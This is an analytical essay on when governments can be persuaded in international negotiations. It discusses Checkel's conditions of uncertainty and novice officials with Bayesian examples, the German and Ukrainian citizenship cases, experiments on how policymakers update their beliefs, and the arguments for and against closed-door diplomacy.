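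The two conditions often occur together, but not always. A central banker with thirty years' experience may be very uncertain in the middle of a banking crisis. A fisheries minister who took office last week is a novice, but her ministry may have held the same view of quotas for decades and its staff will brief her accordingly, so her government may still be hard to persuade.

### What governments are uncertain about

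*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) lists things that national security officials have to guess at, such as whether a strategy will work, what other states can and intend to do, and where a negotiating partner's bottom line lies. These are all uncertainties about the outside world, but a government may also be unsure what it wants. Checkel's hypothesis refers only to a novel and uncertain environment and doesn't specify which kind of uncertainty he means, though the difference matters a good deal.

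Suppose a company wants to mine metals from the seabed off a small coastal state, and neighbouring states propose a regional ban. The state's government may not know whether mining would ruin its fishing grounds. This is a question of fact, so the government will look for people who know the answer, often an epistemic community (a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims). Good evidence should persuade the government and probably bring its views closer to those of other governments that have seen the same evidence. But the evidence changes only how the government tries to protect its fisheries or raise revenue, and rationalists expect that as much as constructivists do.

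The government may also wonder whether its neighbours would keep to the ban or quietly license mines. Argument is much less useful here because the neighbours, who know their own plans, would promise to comply whether or not they meant it. A sensible government will ask for inspections or wait to see what they do. Uncertainty about other states should therefore lead to caution and demands for guarantees more often than to persuasion.

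Or the government may not know which outcome it prefers, because nobody in the country has ever had to decide what an untouched seabed is worth, or whether people would rather live from mining or from fishing. An argument might then persuade it without new facts, by showing what is at stake or which of its existing commitments apply. This case interests constructivists most, but it is also the hardest to observe, since delegations rarely admit that they don't know their own interests. A government in this position may also prefer to consult its fishermen rather than listen to a foreign diplomat.

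### The novice and the veteran

Bayes' rule makes the idea of having little to unlearn more precise. For example, two governments are deciding whether to impose safety rules on a type of chemical plant. Each will impose them if it believes the probability that an accident at such a plant would be serious is 0.60 or higher.

Statisticians often describe a belief about a probability with a Beta distribution. It has two numbers, which work like a tally of past cases. A government with the belief Beta(a, b) thinks as if it had already seen a serious accidents and b minor ones, and it estimates the probability that the next one will be serious as a ÷ (a + b). When new reports come in, it adds them to the tally:

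new estimate = (a + new serious cases) ÷ (a + b + all new cases)

The novice government starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, under which every rate is equally likely, and its estimate is 0.50. The veteran starts with a Beta(20, 80) prior and an estimate of 0.20. Both then read the same ten accident reports, eight of which describe serious accidents. The novice's estimate rises to 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75, and it imposes the rules. The veteran's estimate rises to 28 ÷ 110, or about 0.25, and it decides against imposing them.

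Neither government has made a mistake, because ten cases should count for little against a hundred. If serious accidents kept appearing in the reports at the same rate, the veteran government would need 200 reports to raise its estimate to 0.60.

The veteran started with both more experience and a lower estimate than the novice. Adding two more governments shows which difference matters more.

| Government | Prior belief | Estimate before | Estimate after | Imposes the rules? |
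|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Sceptical, little experience | Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 0.60 | Yes, just |
| Undecided, much experience | Beta(50, 50) | 0.50 | 0.53 | No |
| Veteran | Beta(20, 80) | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |

In this example, a sceptic who has never thought much about the issue is easier to persuade than an undecided expert, because the sceptic has less experience with it.

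A novice's view is also easy to reverse. If the next ten reports include only two serious accidents, the novice's estimate falls back to 0.50, below its threshold for acting, while the veteran's stays at 0.25. A government that signs a treaty on little evidence may regret it a year later, so persuaders have a reason to get the signature quickly.

The reports in this example could have been sent by post, without any discussion, and Checkel concedes that a rationalist might find his first two conditions sufficient to explain learning. Rationalists and constructivists both expect novices to change their minds more than veterans do, so that finding alone can't show which explanation is right.

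Argument could also change the threshold of 0.60, which reflects how a government weighs the harm from accidents against the cost of the rules. If someone convinced the veteran that workers' lives deserved much more weight, it might act at 0.25 without changing its view of the facts. That would be a change in its values, which the size of its tally wouldn't predict.

### Citizenship in Germany and Ukraine

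Checkel used his interviews to compare Germany and Ukraine, which received the same outside advice. In the 1990s the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, promoted more inclusive rules on citizenship. It wanted states to integrate immigrants faster, tolerate dual citizenship and protect minority languages and cultures. Checkel expected German officials to respond mainly to pressure and Ukrainian officials to be more open to persuasion.

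German citizenship law dated from 1913 and was based on descent, a principle the postwar constitution kept. Immigrants who wanted a German passport had to give up their old one, which many were unwilling to do. Checkel contrasts a German Interior Ministry official, who had dealt with the subject for many years, with his Ukrainian counterpart.

The Council's norms had an effect in Germany, mostly by giving arguments to people who already wanted reform. Churches and trade unions took up the cause. In 1992, activists in Berlin launched a citizens' initiative that gathered over a million signatures for dual citizenship and handed out a leaflet describing Germany as an international exception. When Checkel showed a draft of the Council's new treaty to the leader of a Turkish immigrant organisation, he was thrilled to have another argument against the government. But most senior politicians didn't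 change their minds, and in autumn 1997 Chancellor Kohl was still warning against any concession on dual citizenship.

Some younger members of Kohl's party said that discussions with immigrant groups had made them rethink. This may be the study's best evidence for the novice condition, because the younger and older politicians worked in the same open political system, but the younger ones had lived with the old idea of who was German for less time. The evidence is still thin, since it rests largely on what politicians told newspapers, and people who grew up later may have held more liberal views before any immigrant group spoke to them.

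Germany liberalised its law in 1999 and allowed dual citizenship for a limited period. Checkel is sceptical that persuasion had much to do with it. In September 1998 voters had replaced Kohl's government with a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, which brought in a new generation of politicians. When a policy is run by people with long experience of it, waiting for them to be replaced may be quicker than persuading them. Checkel also thinks a country like Germany might have liberalised without the Council, because well-organised groups that favour immigration tend to prevail over a public whose opposition is diffuse.

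Hardly anyone in Kyiv had experience of citizenship policy, because Moscow had made the major decisions in Soviet times. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the presidential administration, was a former academic who had studied constitutional law and local government. According to Checkel, Ukraine had had no real independence for over three hundred years, and its leaders were puzzled about what being Ukrainian meant. They were uncertain about their own interests as well as the facts.

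In June 1993 Ukraine set up a commission on its admission to the Council of Europe, led by First Deputy Foreign Minister Boris Tarasyuk. It met repeatedly in private over two years. Tarasyuk had no clear preferences on minority rights and used the commission to gather advice, while Council of Europe staff reasoned with the Ukrainians instead of lecturing them. When Checkel offered his interviewees a choice of descriptions, most chose persuasion over diplomatic bargaining. Chaliy gave much the same account in articles he published in Ukraine. In 1996 the country adopted a constitution with a civic idea of citizenship, which didn't depend on ethnicity.

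The commission could not have shaped Ukraine's first citizenship law, passed in October 1991, or its law on national minorities, passed in June 1992, because it did not yet exist. Its discussions could have shaped later amendments and the constitution.

A rationalist would also say that Ukraine wanted closer ties with the West as protection against Russia, and would have accepted European norms whatever they contained. Checkel replies that much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, when the country was still debating whether to stay neutral. Ukraine made the strategic decision to move closer to Western institutions only in July 1994, when Leonid Kuchma won the presidency.

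This is a good reply to the claim that officials were carrying out a general Western strategy, but it doesn't address the narrower suspicion that the commission's members agreed with the Council of Europe's staff to help Ukraine join. Getting Ukraine into the Council was the commission's job, so its members had a reason to agree whatever they thought of the advice. This suspicion is hard to dismiss because Kelley found that other governments in the region mostly changed their minority policies when membership depended on it.

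Ukraine had domestic reasons for liberal rules too, since minorities made up over a quarter of its population. Checkel grants that self-interest may explain why the government considered new policies, but he credits the Council's norms with much of their content. He also points out that Croatia, Hungary and Latvia dealt with their minorities in different ways, so the number of minorities in a country doesn't determine what its government sees as its interest.

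Ukraine's record later got worse. By the end of the 1990s the Council of Europe had concerns about Ukraine's treatment of the Crimean Tatars, the status of the Russian language, prison conditions and the use of the death penalty. Checkel calls this involuntary noncompliance. He thinks the officials kept their new beliefs but had little incentive to build the administration needed to carry out the new policy, because the state was still as closed and centralised as when a few of them had been able to change it. His explanation is plausible, but officials who had agreed mainly to get into the Council would probably have behaved the same way once Ukraine had joined. No one had persuaded the wider country either, and some nationalists and political parties still wanted citizenship to be based on ethnicity.

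Checkel has good reasons to call his study a plausibility probe, meaning a check on whether an idea deserves a proper test. Ukraine had uncertainty, novice officials, respected advisers, patient discussion and privacy all at once, so any of them might have made the difference. He also considered further cases impractical because reconstructing what individual officials thought takes so much time and material. The most useful addition would have been a country with novice officials and open, noisy politics.

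Citizenship policy was new to the Ukrainians, but the Council of Europe had worked on it for years and had experienced staff to send. When an issue is new to everyone, the persuader may have no evidence from past experience to offer and may be as unsure as the target. Checkel's theory doesn't cover that situation well because, as he admits, it allows only the target's preferences to change.

### What officials do with new evidence

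Researchers have since given officials new evidence and measured how much their beliefs changed. These experiments involve much less guesswork about motives, but they mostly measure beliefs about facts.

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports in-person interviews with 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference (COP21). The policymakers, whose job was to use climate science, represented more than 100 countries. More than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. Each gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100. They then saw the major climate models' forecasts for one emissions path and gave new probabilities, assuming the world followed that path.

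Someone who isn't a climate scientist has little reason to depart from the models on such a question. About 19 per cent of the participants adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61 per cent moved towards them, but 18 per cent didn't move at all. Overall, the answers stayed closer to participants' earlier beliefs than to the forecasts.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 140 European business students who had trained to represent countries in a simulated climate negotiation. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved further towards the models' forecasts, and 25 per cent adopted them almost exactly. Their median confidence in their initial answers was 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for the policymakers. The two groups differ much like the novice and the undecided expert in the Bayesian example, who start from the same estimate but give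 it different weight.

Among the other policymakers, those who were more confident stayed further from the scientific forecasts. Among active negotiators, confidence made no difference, and as a group they ended up further from the forecasts than either the other policymakers or the students. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may hesitate, perhaps without noticing it, to give figures that differ from their country's official position. If so, negotiators can be poor targets for persuasion even when they have little confidence in their own views, because their job is to represent their government's.

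The researchers also raise a less damning possibility, that some participants may have answered a slightly different question, about what would really happen to the climate. Negotiators who expected governments to break their promises, perhaps from experience, would then have predicted more warming than the models showed. The measurements were also fairly rough. Only 18 per cent of participants gave initial probabilities that added up to 100 per cent, so the researchers had to rescale the rest.

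A person who knows little about a subject may still not be a novice in Checkel's sense, if they already hold firm beliefs about it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville 2023) compared government officials with aid agency staff and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The officials were less familiar with the development programmes than the other two groups, yet they expected the programmes to work better and were more certain of it. Inexperience therefore makes a government easy to persuade only if its officials realise how little experience they have.

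When Vivalt and Coville showed participants results from evaluations, people changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were and became overconfident. A Bayesian with the same starting beliefs and evidence would have given a range of likely effects about 45 per cent wider. Inattention to precision can help a persuader, since a weak study may impress officials almost as much as a strong one. The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the officials, so research training is not an obvious remedy. The participants were mostly mid-level people with an interest in evaluation, and only 162 of the 526 eligible people completed the survey.

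National security officials also tend to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports this from a study of about 2,000 of them. In his first condition, Checkel expects uncertainty to motivate officials to analyse new information, but overconfident officials may not notice that they are uncertain. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, which suggests that a persuader could benefit from first showing officials how often people in their position have been wrong.

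The same research found a tendency among officials to believe false statements. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes surveys that asked some officials for the chances that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the reverse. If officials had no bias towards agreeing, the average answers to the two questions should add up to about 100 per cent. If they lean towards whatever claim they read, whoever words the question has an advantage, particularly on a new issue that nobody has put into words yet.

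Changing an official's beliefs can change policy when the official has the power to act on them. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and some then learned the result of an earlier study. Those who did moved their estimates part of the way towards that result on average, and further when the study had a large sample. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

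The second experiment covered 1,818 municipalities. The researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32 per cent. That is a respectable effect for such a short session, but the letters were cheap and easy to send. The mayors also had considerable power over local policy and didn't need another country's consent. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that their result might not extend to harder or more expensive policies.

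### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

A government that doesn't know whether a problem is serious can also decide to do nothing until it knows more, and this is often the rational choice. The government that is easiest to persuade has the best reason to ask for more study. In the Bayesian example, the novice government can calculate before any accident reports arrive that there is a 36 per cent chance that ten of them will raise its estimate to 0.60 or above. It should therefore want to see them before it decides. The veteran can calculate that even ten serious accidents out of ten would raise its estimate only to about 0.27, so it has no reason to ask for the reports.

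The reason for waiting should weaken as evidence comes in. Once the novice has read ten reports and reached 0.75, ten more have only about a 6 per cent chance of bringing it back below 0.60. A government that still insists on further research then may have another motive, such as protecting its chemical industry. Real disputes are seldom this clear, because the government can also deny that the reports are relevant. It still helps to ask a reluctant delegation in advance what result would change its mind, because one that can't name such a result probably isn't waiting for evidence.

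The comparative project on treaty talks didn't find that uncertainty helped persuasion, although its researchers had expected it to. Delay may be part of the reason. Wishful reading of the evidence may also contribute, but the experimental evidence for this is mixed. Vivalt and Coville's participants responded more to good news than to bad news, whereas the Brazilian mayors showed little sign of doing so, although that study couldn't measure the difference very precisely.

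People seem to welcome different evidence about climate change depending on what they already believe. The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs About Climate Change* summarises a study in which people with a strong belief in man-made warming changed their views far more after unexpectedly bad forecasts than after unexpectedly good ones, while others showed the opposite pattern. It is hard to call the believers' reaction wishful thinking, since nobody hopes for a hotter planet. But because each group more readily accepted the evidence that suited it, the same mixed evidence could push the two further apart.

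The Paris experiment gives scientists some reason not to hide their disagreements from governments. Policymakers who saw every model's individual estimate moved closer to the forecasts than those who saw only the average and the range, except in their answers about warming above four degrees. The format made no difference to the students, so the effect may be limited to people who already know the debate.

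Officials in an unfamiliar situation may also copy another country without much thought, which Checkel recognises as an easy way to reduce uncertainty. A crisis makes copying more tempting because it leaves less time for analysis. Unfamiliar situations and crises are supposed to make officials think harder, but they can also lead them to copy instead. Chaliy discussed Ukraine's citizenship rules at length in print and in interviews, which by Checkel's own test counts against simple copying in his case. But he was also responsible for those rules, and explaining them to the public was part of his job.

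## Does persuasion work better behind closed doors?

Ukraine's commission met in private, and Checkel's fifth condition is that privacy helps persuasion in general. A delegate who admits in an open session that the other side has a point will hear the remark quoted for the rest of the conference, and may read it in the newspapers at home. In a closed room, the same admission carries little risk, and the delegate can take it back the next morning.

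James Madison made much the same argument about the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787. He said in old age that if the members had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt bound to defend their first opinions to stay consistent. Because the debates were secret, they could give up an opinion as soon as they stopped believing it.

Ulbert and colleagues found private meetings most useful when negotiators have fixed preferences or detailed instructions but would still rather cooperate than fail. Behind closed doors, these negotiators can "think out aloud" about solutions they have no authority to propose. At summits of EU leaders, for example, the chair sees delegations separately in "confession talks". Conference secretariats can provide some of the same privacy in writing by circulating non-papers, unofficial documents that narrow down the options or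 contain specific questions for each delegation.

Privacy may help persuasion, but it also helps bargaining. A leader who tells the chair in private what he would settle for has revealed his bottom line without changing it. Ulbert and colleagues often saw small groups finish the controversial passages of a text behind closed doors, especially near the end of a conference, but the secrecy usually kept the researchers from finding out whether the groups had argued or bargained.

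### Elster's case for an audience

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster is usually cited for the opposite view, that an audience has a civilising effect. He argued that hardly anyone can defend a proposal in public by saying it would make him richer. The speaker has to claim that it is good for everyone, and others can then test the proposal against that claim. For example, a landowner who defends a grain tariff as a way to secure the nation's food will have trouble explaining why the tariff should also cover his racehorses.

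Elster also thought that a hypocrite can't pick a principle that matches his interests too neatly, because listeners will see through him, and that he has to stick to the principle later when it no longer suits him. Proposals therefore move some way towards the common good even if nobody is sincere. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy.

He compared the Philadelphia convention with the French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91. In Philadelphia, 55 delegates met behind closed doors for nearly four months, and some bargained bluntly. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large ones tried to dominate them. Southern delegates said their states would stay out of the union if it interfered with the slave trade. Both groups got much of what they wanted, since every state received two senators and Congress could not ban the trade for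 twenty years.

In France, about 1,200 deputies debated in front of crowded galleries. They presented their claims as the interests of the nation, as Elster's theory predicts. But spectators also shouted speakers down, and lists of deputies who had voted the wrong way circulated in Paris. Elster concluded that an audience keeps speakers from openly arguing from self-interest but makes debate more passionate. He also thought that secrecy in Philadelphia had allowed serious discussion alongside the bargaining, which is why people on both sides of this debate cite him.

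The comparison is a good illustration but a weak test. The French assembly was more than twenty times as large and met during a revolution, and its deputies could not threaten to walk away as easily as the American states could. The effect of publicity must also depend on who is watching, since spectators in Charleston might well have cheered the southern delegates on.

Checkel, in *Persuasion in International Institutions*, doubts that politicians who use a principle strategically ever come to believe in it. He has seen neither a good explanation of how this would happen nor much evidence that it does. He has the same doubt about a well-known project on human rights by Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, in which rhetorical entrapment eventually leads governments to accept the norms.

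His doubt is fair, but an audience can change what governments agree to without changing their minds, as in Schimmelfennig's account of EU enlargement. Elster's effect is therefore stronger as an argument for publicity than as evidence about persuasion.

Ulbert and colleagues expected Elster and Checkel each to be right in some circumstances. A lawyer in court has to give reasons, because the judge is impartial and will decide the case. A politician on television mostly wants to rally people who already agree with him, so he repeats slogans. In the negotiations they studied, public argument seemed to work best when speakers needed the audience's consent and did not know its preferences. When speakers thought they knew what the audience wanted and that it would not change its mind, they made ritual appeals instead.

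### What a watched representative does

The political scientist David Stasavage used game theory to explain why an audience can stop representatives from acting on what they know. In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) he modelled open and closed international bargaining, and he later developed a related model of deliberation. The deliberation model assumes that people at home know less about a proposal than their representative does and aren't sure that the representative is on their side.

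For example, suppose a country is negotiating a treaty on sharing a river. The figures here are invented. Its farmers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the treaty would be good for them. Their representative gets a confidential briefing on whether it would be, and the briefing is right 80 per cent of the time. Nine in ten representatives are loyal and want whatever is best for the farmers, but one in ten is captured and wants the treaty regardless, perhaps because he hopes for a well-paid post on the river commission.

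A loyal representative receives a favourable briefing. Her estimate of the chance that the treaty is good rises to:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

On the merits she should support it. But the farmers haven't seen the briefing. They know that a captured representative always supports the treaty, while a loyal one would support it only after a favourable briefing, which happens 38 per cent of the time. If she speaks for the treaty in public, their confidence in her loyalty falls from 90 per cent to 77:

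(0.9 × 0.38) ÷ (0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1) ≈ 0.77

If she speaks against the treaty, their confidence rises to 100 per cent. A representative who cares enough about keeping her job will therefore speak against it.

The farmers will come to expect this. Once loyal representatives oppose the treaty whatever they have read, the farmers will assume that anyone who supports it has been captured. Captured representatives who want to keep their jobs then have to oppose it too, and the farmers learn nothing from the debate. If representatives had spoken honestly, a speech in favour would have raised the farmers' estimate of the chance that the treaty was good from 30 to 56 per cent. Instead it stays at 30. The other country's representatives may be doing the same for an audience with the opposite view, in which case the two publics disagree as much as before.

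In a closed meeting of many delegations, the farmers see only the final text, so they can't tell what their representative argued for. A loyal representative can then follow her briefing, but a captured one can push for the treaty without anyone at home noticing.

Whether this loss of accountability is worth accepting depends on how many representatives are captured. In the example, where a tenth are captured, a representative takes the position that is right for the farmers 75 per cent of the time in private, compared with 70 per cent when everyone opposes the treaty in public. If a third were captured, the figure for private meetings would fall to 63 per cent and the farmers would be better off with open meetings. Private and public meetings serve the farmers equally well when one in five representatives is captured. People who distrust their government therefore have a good reason to demand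 open negotiations, even though public debate in these conditions conveys no information.

Meeting behind closed doors doesn't always stop politicians from trying to please voters. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians with separate constituencies who receive private evidence about a policy and then deliberate in secret. Under certain conditions, they still misrepresent their evidence to their colleagues, because voters can see which policy the group adopts and each politician wants it to be popular at home.

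A negotiator may also want to look competent. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith assume that skilled negotiators are better at judging what the other side wants. Unskilled negotiators in their model bargain more aggressively when the people they represent can watch every move, because they want to hide their lack of skill.

Toughness in public is a poor way to reach an agreement, but it can help a negotiator get better terms. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* models a case in which one negotiator's constituents can break off open talks halfway through if they dislike how things are going. This risk makes the other side less likely to reject offers, so the negotiator being watched can ask for more. A government that might benefit from privacy when trying to persuade could therefore still prefer to bargain in public.

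Secrecy can also harm countries outside the talks. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines disputes at the World Trade Organization, whose rules steer governments towards private consultations before a case goes further. Governments seem more likely to settle in private, but the study uses trade flows for the disputed products to argue that privacy also lets them make deals at other countries' expense.

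### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The best-known evidence on whether people speak differently when others will read their words comes from the US central bank. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, meets in private. Staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, but most members did not know that anyone kept verbatim transcripts. They found out in 1993, when Congress pressed for more openness, and the committee began publishing the transcripts with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that others would read their words.

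Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan warned Congress that if members of the Fed's rate-setting committee had to worry about their half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested a version of this worry. They modeled committee members who care about their careers, then used the transcripts to compare how often members voiced disagreement before and after the change. Members became more reluctant to dissent, even though the transcripts would not be public for five years. In their 2004 working paper, Meade and Stasavage report that this was true of both the interest rate and the committee's "bias", its stated leaning about future changes.

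FOMC members disagreed more often in their meetings than their formal votes showed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, counted objections inside the meetings as well as formal votes. Members officially dissented in 7.5 per cent of votes, but about 30 per cent of them disagreed in the discussion of short-term interest rates. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 9 per cent of official decisions and 40 per cent of private conference votes.

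The study has two advantages over most research on diplomacy. The committee did the same job before and after the change, and the transcripts record what members said, so researchers don't have to rely on members' memories. But economic conditions and some of the committee's members also changed during the 1990s, and a before-and-after comparison can't completely separate the effects of those changes from the effect of publication. Some of the real debate may also have moved to informal conversations before the meetings, which leave no transcript. If so, readers of the transcripts would overestimate how much disagreement had disappeared.

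Less dissent probably means fewer opportunities for persuasion, because an objection that nobody makes can't convince a colleague. But objections made in private may not convince anyone either. Greenspan's proposals nearly always passed unchanged after the discussion. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes newer evidence that the Chair's preferred rate change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Debate still influences how the committee sees the options and the risks, but closing a meeting doesn't prevent a chair from dominating it through rank.

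### Committees in Strasbourg and Brussels

Checkel's evidence on private settings comes partly from two expert committees that the Council of Europe set up in the early 1990s, one on national minorities and the other on nationality. Both brought together government representatives and specialists, and worked away from the public. Checkel interviewed members in five rounds over five years and read confidential summaries of nearly all the meetings.

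Members of the committee on minorities bargained from fixed positions throughout its five years and hardly tried to persuade each other. The war in Bosnia had made minorities a highly contentious subject. At one of the first sessions, France and Turkey both declared that they had no national minorities and would not change this view.

Nationality was a rather boring subject at the time. Members spent their early meetings on how to streamline immigration procedures. They began to talk freely in a small working group about what nationality meant in a changing Europe. They tried to convince each other with examples and logic, and the others thought highly of one of the persuaders, which also helped. Checkel thinks that at least two people fundamentally rethought their views.

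Neither committee met in public, so closed doors can't explain the difference between them. Checkel attributes it to the working group being small and its subject not being very politicised. As in his study of Ukraine, he can't separate the effects of the two, and the respected persuader may also have contributed. Only two people were converted, although that may be enough in a small group drafting a treaty. The minorities committee is more useful to anyone organising a negotiation, because it shows that a subject can become politicised even when the meetings stay private.

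The Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin looked for Elster's civilising effect among business lobbyists, who might be expected to argue from self-interest. He examined their letters to the European Commission and the Swedish government, and compared their behaviour in private and public settings. *Dressed for Politics* (2004) concludes that more transparency will not make lobbyists behave any better than they already do, because they relied on arguments about the public interest in private too. This makes sense, because officials need reasons that will persuade their colleagues, and they can't do much with a letter that says only that a rule would hurt a company's profits.

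Naurin's result weakens both the case for publicity and a simple version of the case for privacy. If people give public-spirited reasons even in confidence, hearing such reasons in a closed meeting is not evidence that anyone is being candid.

He later interviewed government representatives in the working groups of the EU Council, where national governments negotiate European laws. *Most Common When Least Important* (2010) reports that governments deliberated most where less was at stake, which fits Checkel's dull committee on nationality. A meeting may be good for changing minds partly because governments don't care much about its subject. This suggests that privacy can help only so much, because governments will care about the most important subjects wherever they meet.

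### Persuading the capital

A delegate who changes his mind in a closed meeting still has to deal with his own government. The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains abroad and at home at the same time. The negotiator can sign only an agreement that his domestic constituents would accept, and the range of such agreements is called his win-set. In the usual version, interests are fixed at both levels. Ulbert and colleagues suggest that "two-level arguing" may be a better description, because people also try to change minds at both levels.

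Persuasion can start at home or in the international negotiations. In the campaigns on landmines, climate change and the International Criminal Court, non-governmental organisations had to persuade people at home before they could influence their governments' positions abroad. A negotiator who has become convinced that his country's position is untenable has to persuade his ministry, and perhaps the legislature and the public. Ulbert and colleagues think this requires a democratic system with a public open to persuasion.

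The conditions that helped to persuade the delegate are usually missing at home. His superiors may not know or trust the people who convinced him, and may suspect that he has started to represent the other side. Suppose a delegate has a 60 per cent chance of being convinced in private but only a 30 per cent chance in public. If he could then convince his government 40 per cent of the time after a private meeting, and 80 per cent of the time after a public debate that people at home had followed, the overall chance of convincing the government would be 24 per cent either way. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a study that only measures whether delegates were convinced could find that privacy helps even when it makes their governments no more likely to be convinced.

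The EU's permanent representatives, who are national ambassadors in Brussels, meet every week behind closed doors to prepare ministers' decisions. Jeffrey Lewis, a political scientist who interviewed many of them, found that they trusted each other, looked for consensus by habit, and expected a colleague to justify a demand or drop it. They still defended national interests, but they also argued with their own governments for better instructions.

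His findings are probably the best evidence for closed settings in diplomacy, but they depend on more than the closed doors. The ambassadors stay for years and negotiate with each other repeatedly. One of them may give way today because he expects a favour next month, which would be a long-running bargain and not persuasion. Checkel adds, from his collaborators' research on the EU, that scholars can't judge the effect of these settings without considering the national and international organisations that officials already belong to. Delegates who meet for a single fortnight can't rely on the same trust or expect their governments to give them the same freedom to negotiate.

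Sometimes a delegate can't change position because of the legislature at home. During talks on a convention against child labour, an American delegate explained to outsiders why his delegation opposed certain wording on child soldiers and had pressed others to support its position. He said that controversial clauses might lead the US Senate to reject the whole convention. Even if a better argument had convinced him, it would not have helped much, because the Senate still needed convincing.

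Woodrow Wilson had the same problem on a larger scale. In 1918 the US president called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", but the following year he and the other leaders settled the main terms of the Treaty of Versailles in closed meetings. The Senate refused to approve the treaty, and the United States never joined the League of Nations that Wilson had worked for. Opposition at home had many causes, and open talks in Paris might have collapsed. But meeting in private only postponed Wilson's fight over the treaty at home.

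Delaying opposition can still be worthwhile. Critics who follow every session can attack each concession before anyone knows what the country will get in return. If they first see a finished agreement, they have to weigh the concessions against the gains. The Philadelphia delegates drafted the Constitution in secret and published it complete. Madison and his allies then had to defend it publicly for months, in newspapers and state conventions, to get it adopted. It passed narrowly in some states, including Virginia (89 to 79) and New York (30 to 27).

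### Different settings for different stages

Publicity is most useful at the start of a negotiation, when governments are deciding whether to discuss a subject at all. A powerful government can keep an item off the agenda more easily if nobody outside knows it was proposed. Campaigners and small states need an audience because they have little to offer or to threaten with.

Once governments have agreed to talk, small expert groups are a good place to work out what the problem is. They should start before the public becomes angry about the subject, since positions in the committee on minorities hardened almost immediately. Their findings can be published even if their discussions stay private, which would let governments at home read them before their delegates return with new ideas.

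Private meetings are best suited to the later stages of a negotiation, when plenary sessions have reached a stalemate and the remaining disagreement is between a few governments with known and fairly fixed positions. Ulbert and colleagues mostly saw negotiators use them at this stage. They are less suitable when many delegations whose consent is needed are still undecided, because those delegations can judge the competing arguments. In the talks on the International Criminal Court, for instance, arguments had more influence in meetings under public scrutiny than in private ones.

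When a draft goes to governments and legislatures for approval, negotiators have to make their reasons public, but they don't necessarily have to reveal everything. *The Transparency Tax* (2018) distinguishes openness about what the law requires, the reasons for it and the people behind it, each of which has different drawbacks. A conference could publish the draft and a full account of the arguments for and against each clause without naming who made them. Legislators would then have the reasons that persuaded the delegates, and the delegates could change their minds without explaining an earlier speech. Anonymity would also protect delegates who serve interests other than their country's, so a country that doesn't trust its delegates would still have grounds to object to it.

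## Whose arguments do negotiators accept?

Leaving names off the record protects delegates, but it also hides who made each argument, which they normally use to judge it. Most people at a treaty conference can't check a claim about fish stocks or missile radars themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe.

Ulbert and colleagues borrowed from psychology four reasons an audience may trust a speaker: affection or shared values, consistency in what the speaker tells different audiences, moral authority, and recognised knowledge. They expected the most persuasive speakers to be neutral third parties and people with moral authority or knowledge. Credibility proved crucial in their case studies, but it depended on how the audience saw the speaker, so the same person could be credible to one audience and not to another.

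### What makes a speaker credible

To persuade negotiators, experts had to show that they had reached their results by a method that others accepted and could follow, rather than simply claim to know. Delegates who can't judge a forecast may still be able to judge how someone produced it, which helps standing bodies such as the International Labour Office and the UN's climate panel. Audiences also tend to assume that expertise extends further than it does. For example, a radar engineer has no special authority on what the other side's generals intend.

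Neutrality can be worth more than expertise. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a fish stock is collapsing. A leading biologist, whose findings are right 95 per cent of the time, tells her that it is. But he works for a company that would gain from a fishing ban, and she thinks there is an even chance that he would say so whatever he had found. The chance of hearing this from him is 0.975 if the stock is collapsing and 0.525 if it isn't, so her estimate rises to:

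(0.3 × 0.975) ÷ (0.3 × 0.975 + 0.7 × 0.525) ≈ 0.44

A biologist with no stake in the matter who is right only 75 per cent of the time would have raised her estimate to 56 per cent. But if the leading biologist had said that the stock was healthy, against his employer's interest, her estimate would have fallen to about 2 per cent, just as it would have if he had no employer. Speakers with an obvious interest are therefore most convincing when they argue against that interest.

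Diplomats seem to value neutrality even in people who aren't experts. Ulbert and colleagues think this is one reason representatives of small states often preside over multilateral talks, since others see them as having fewer interests of their own to protect.

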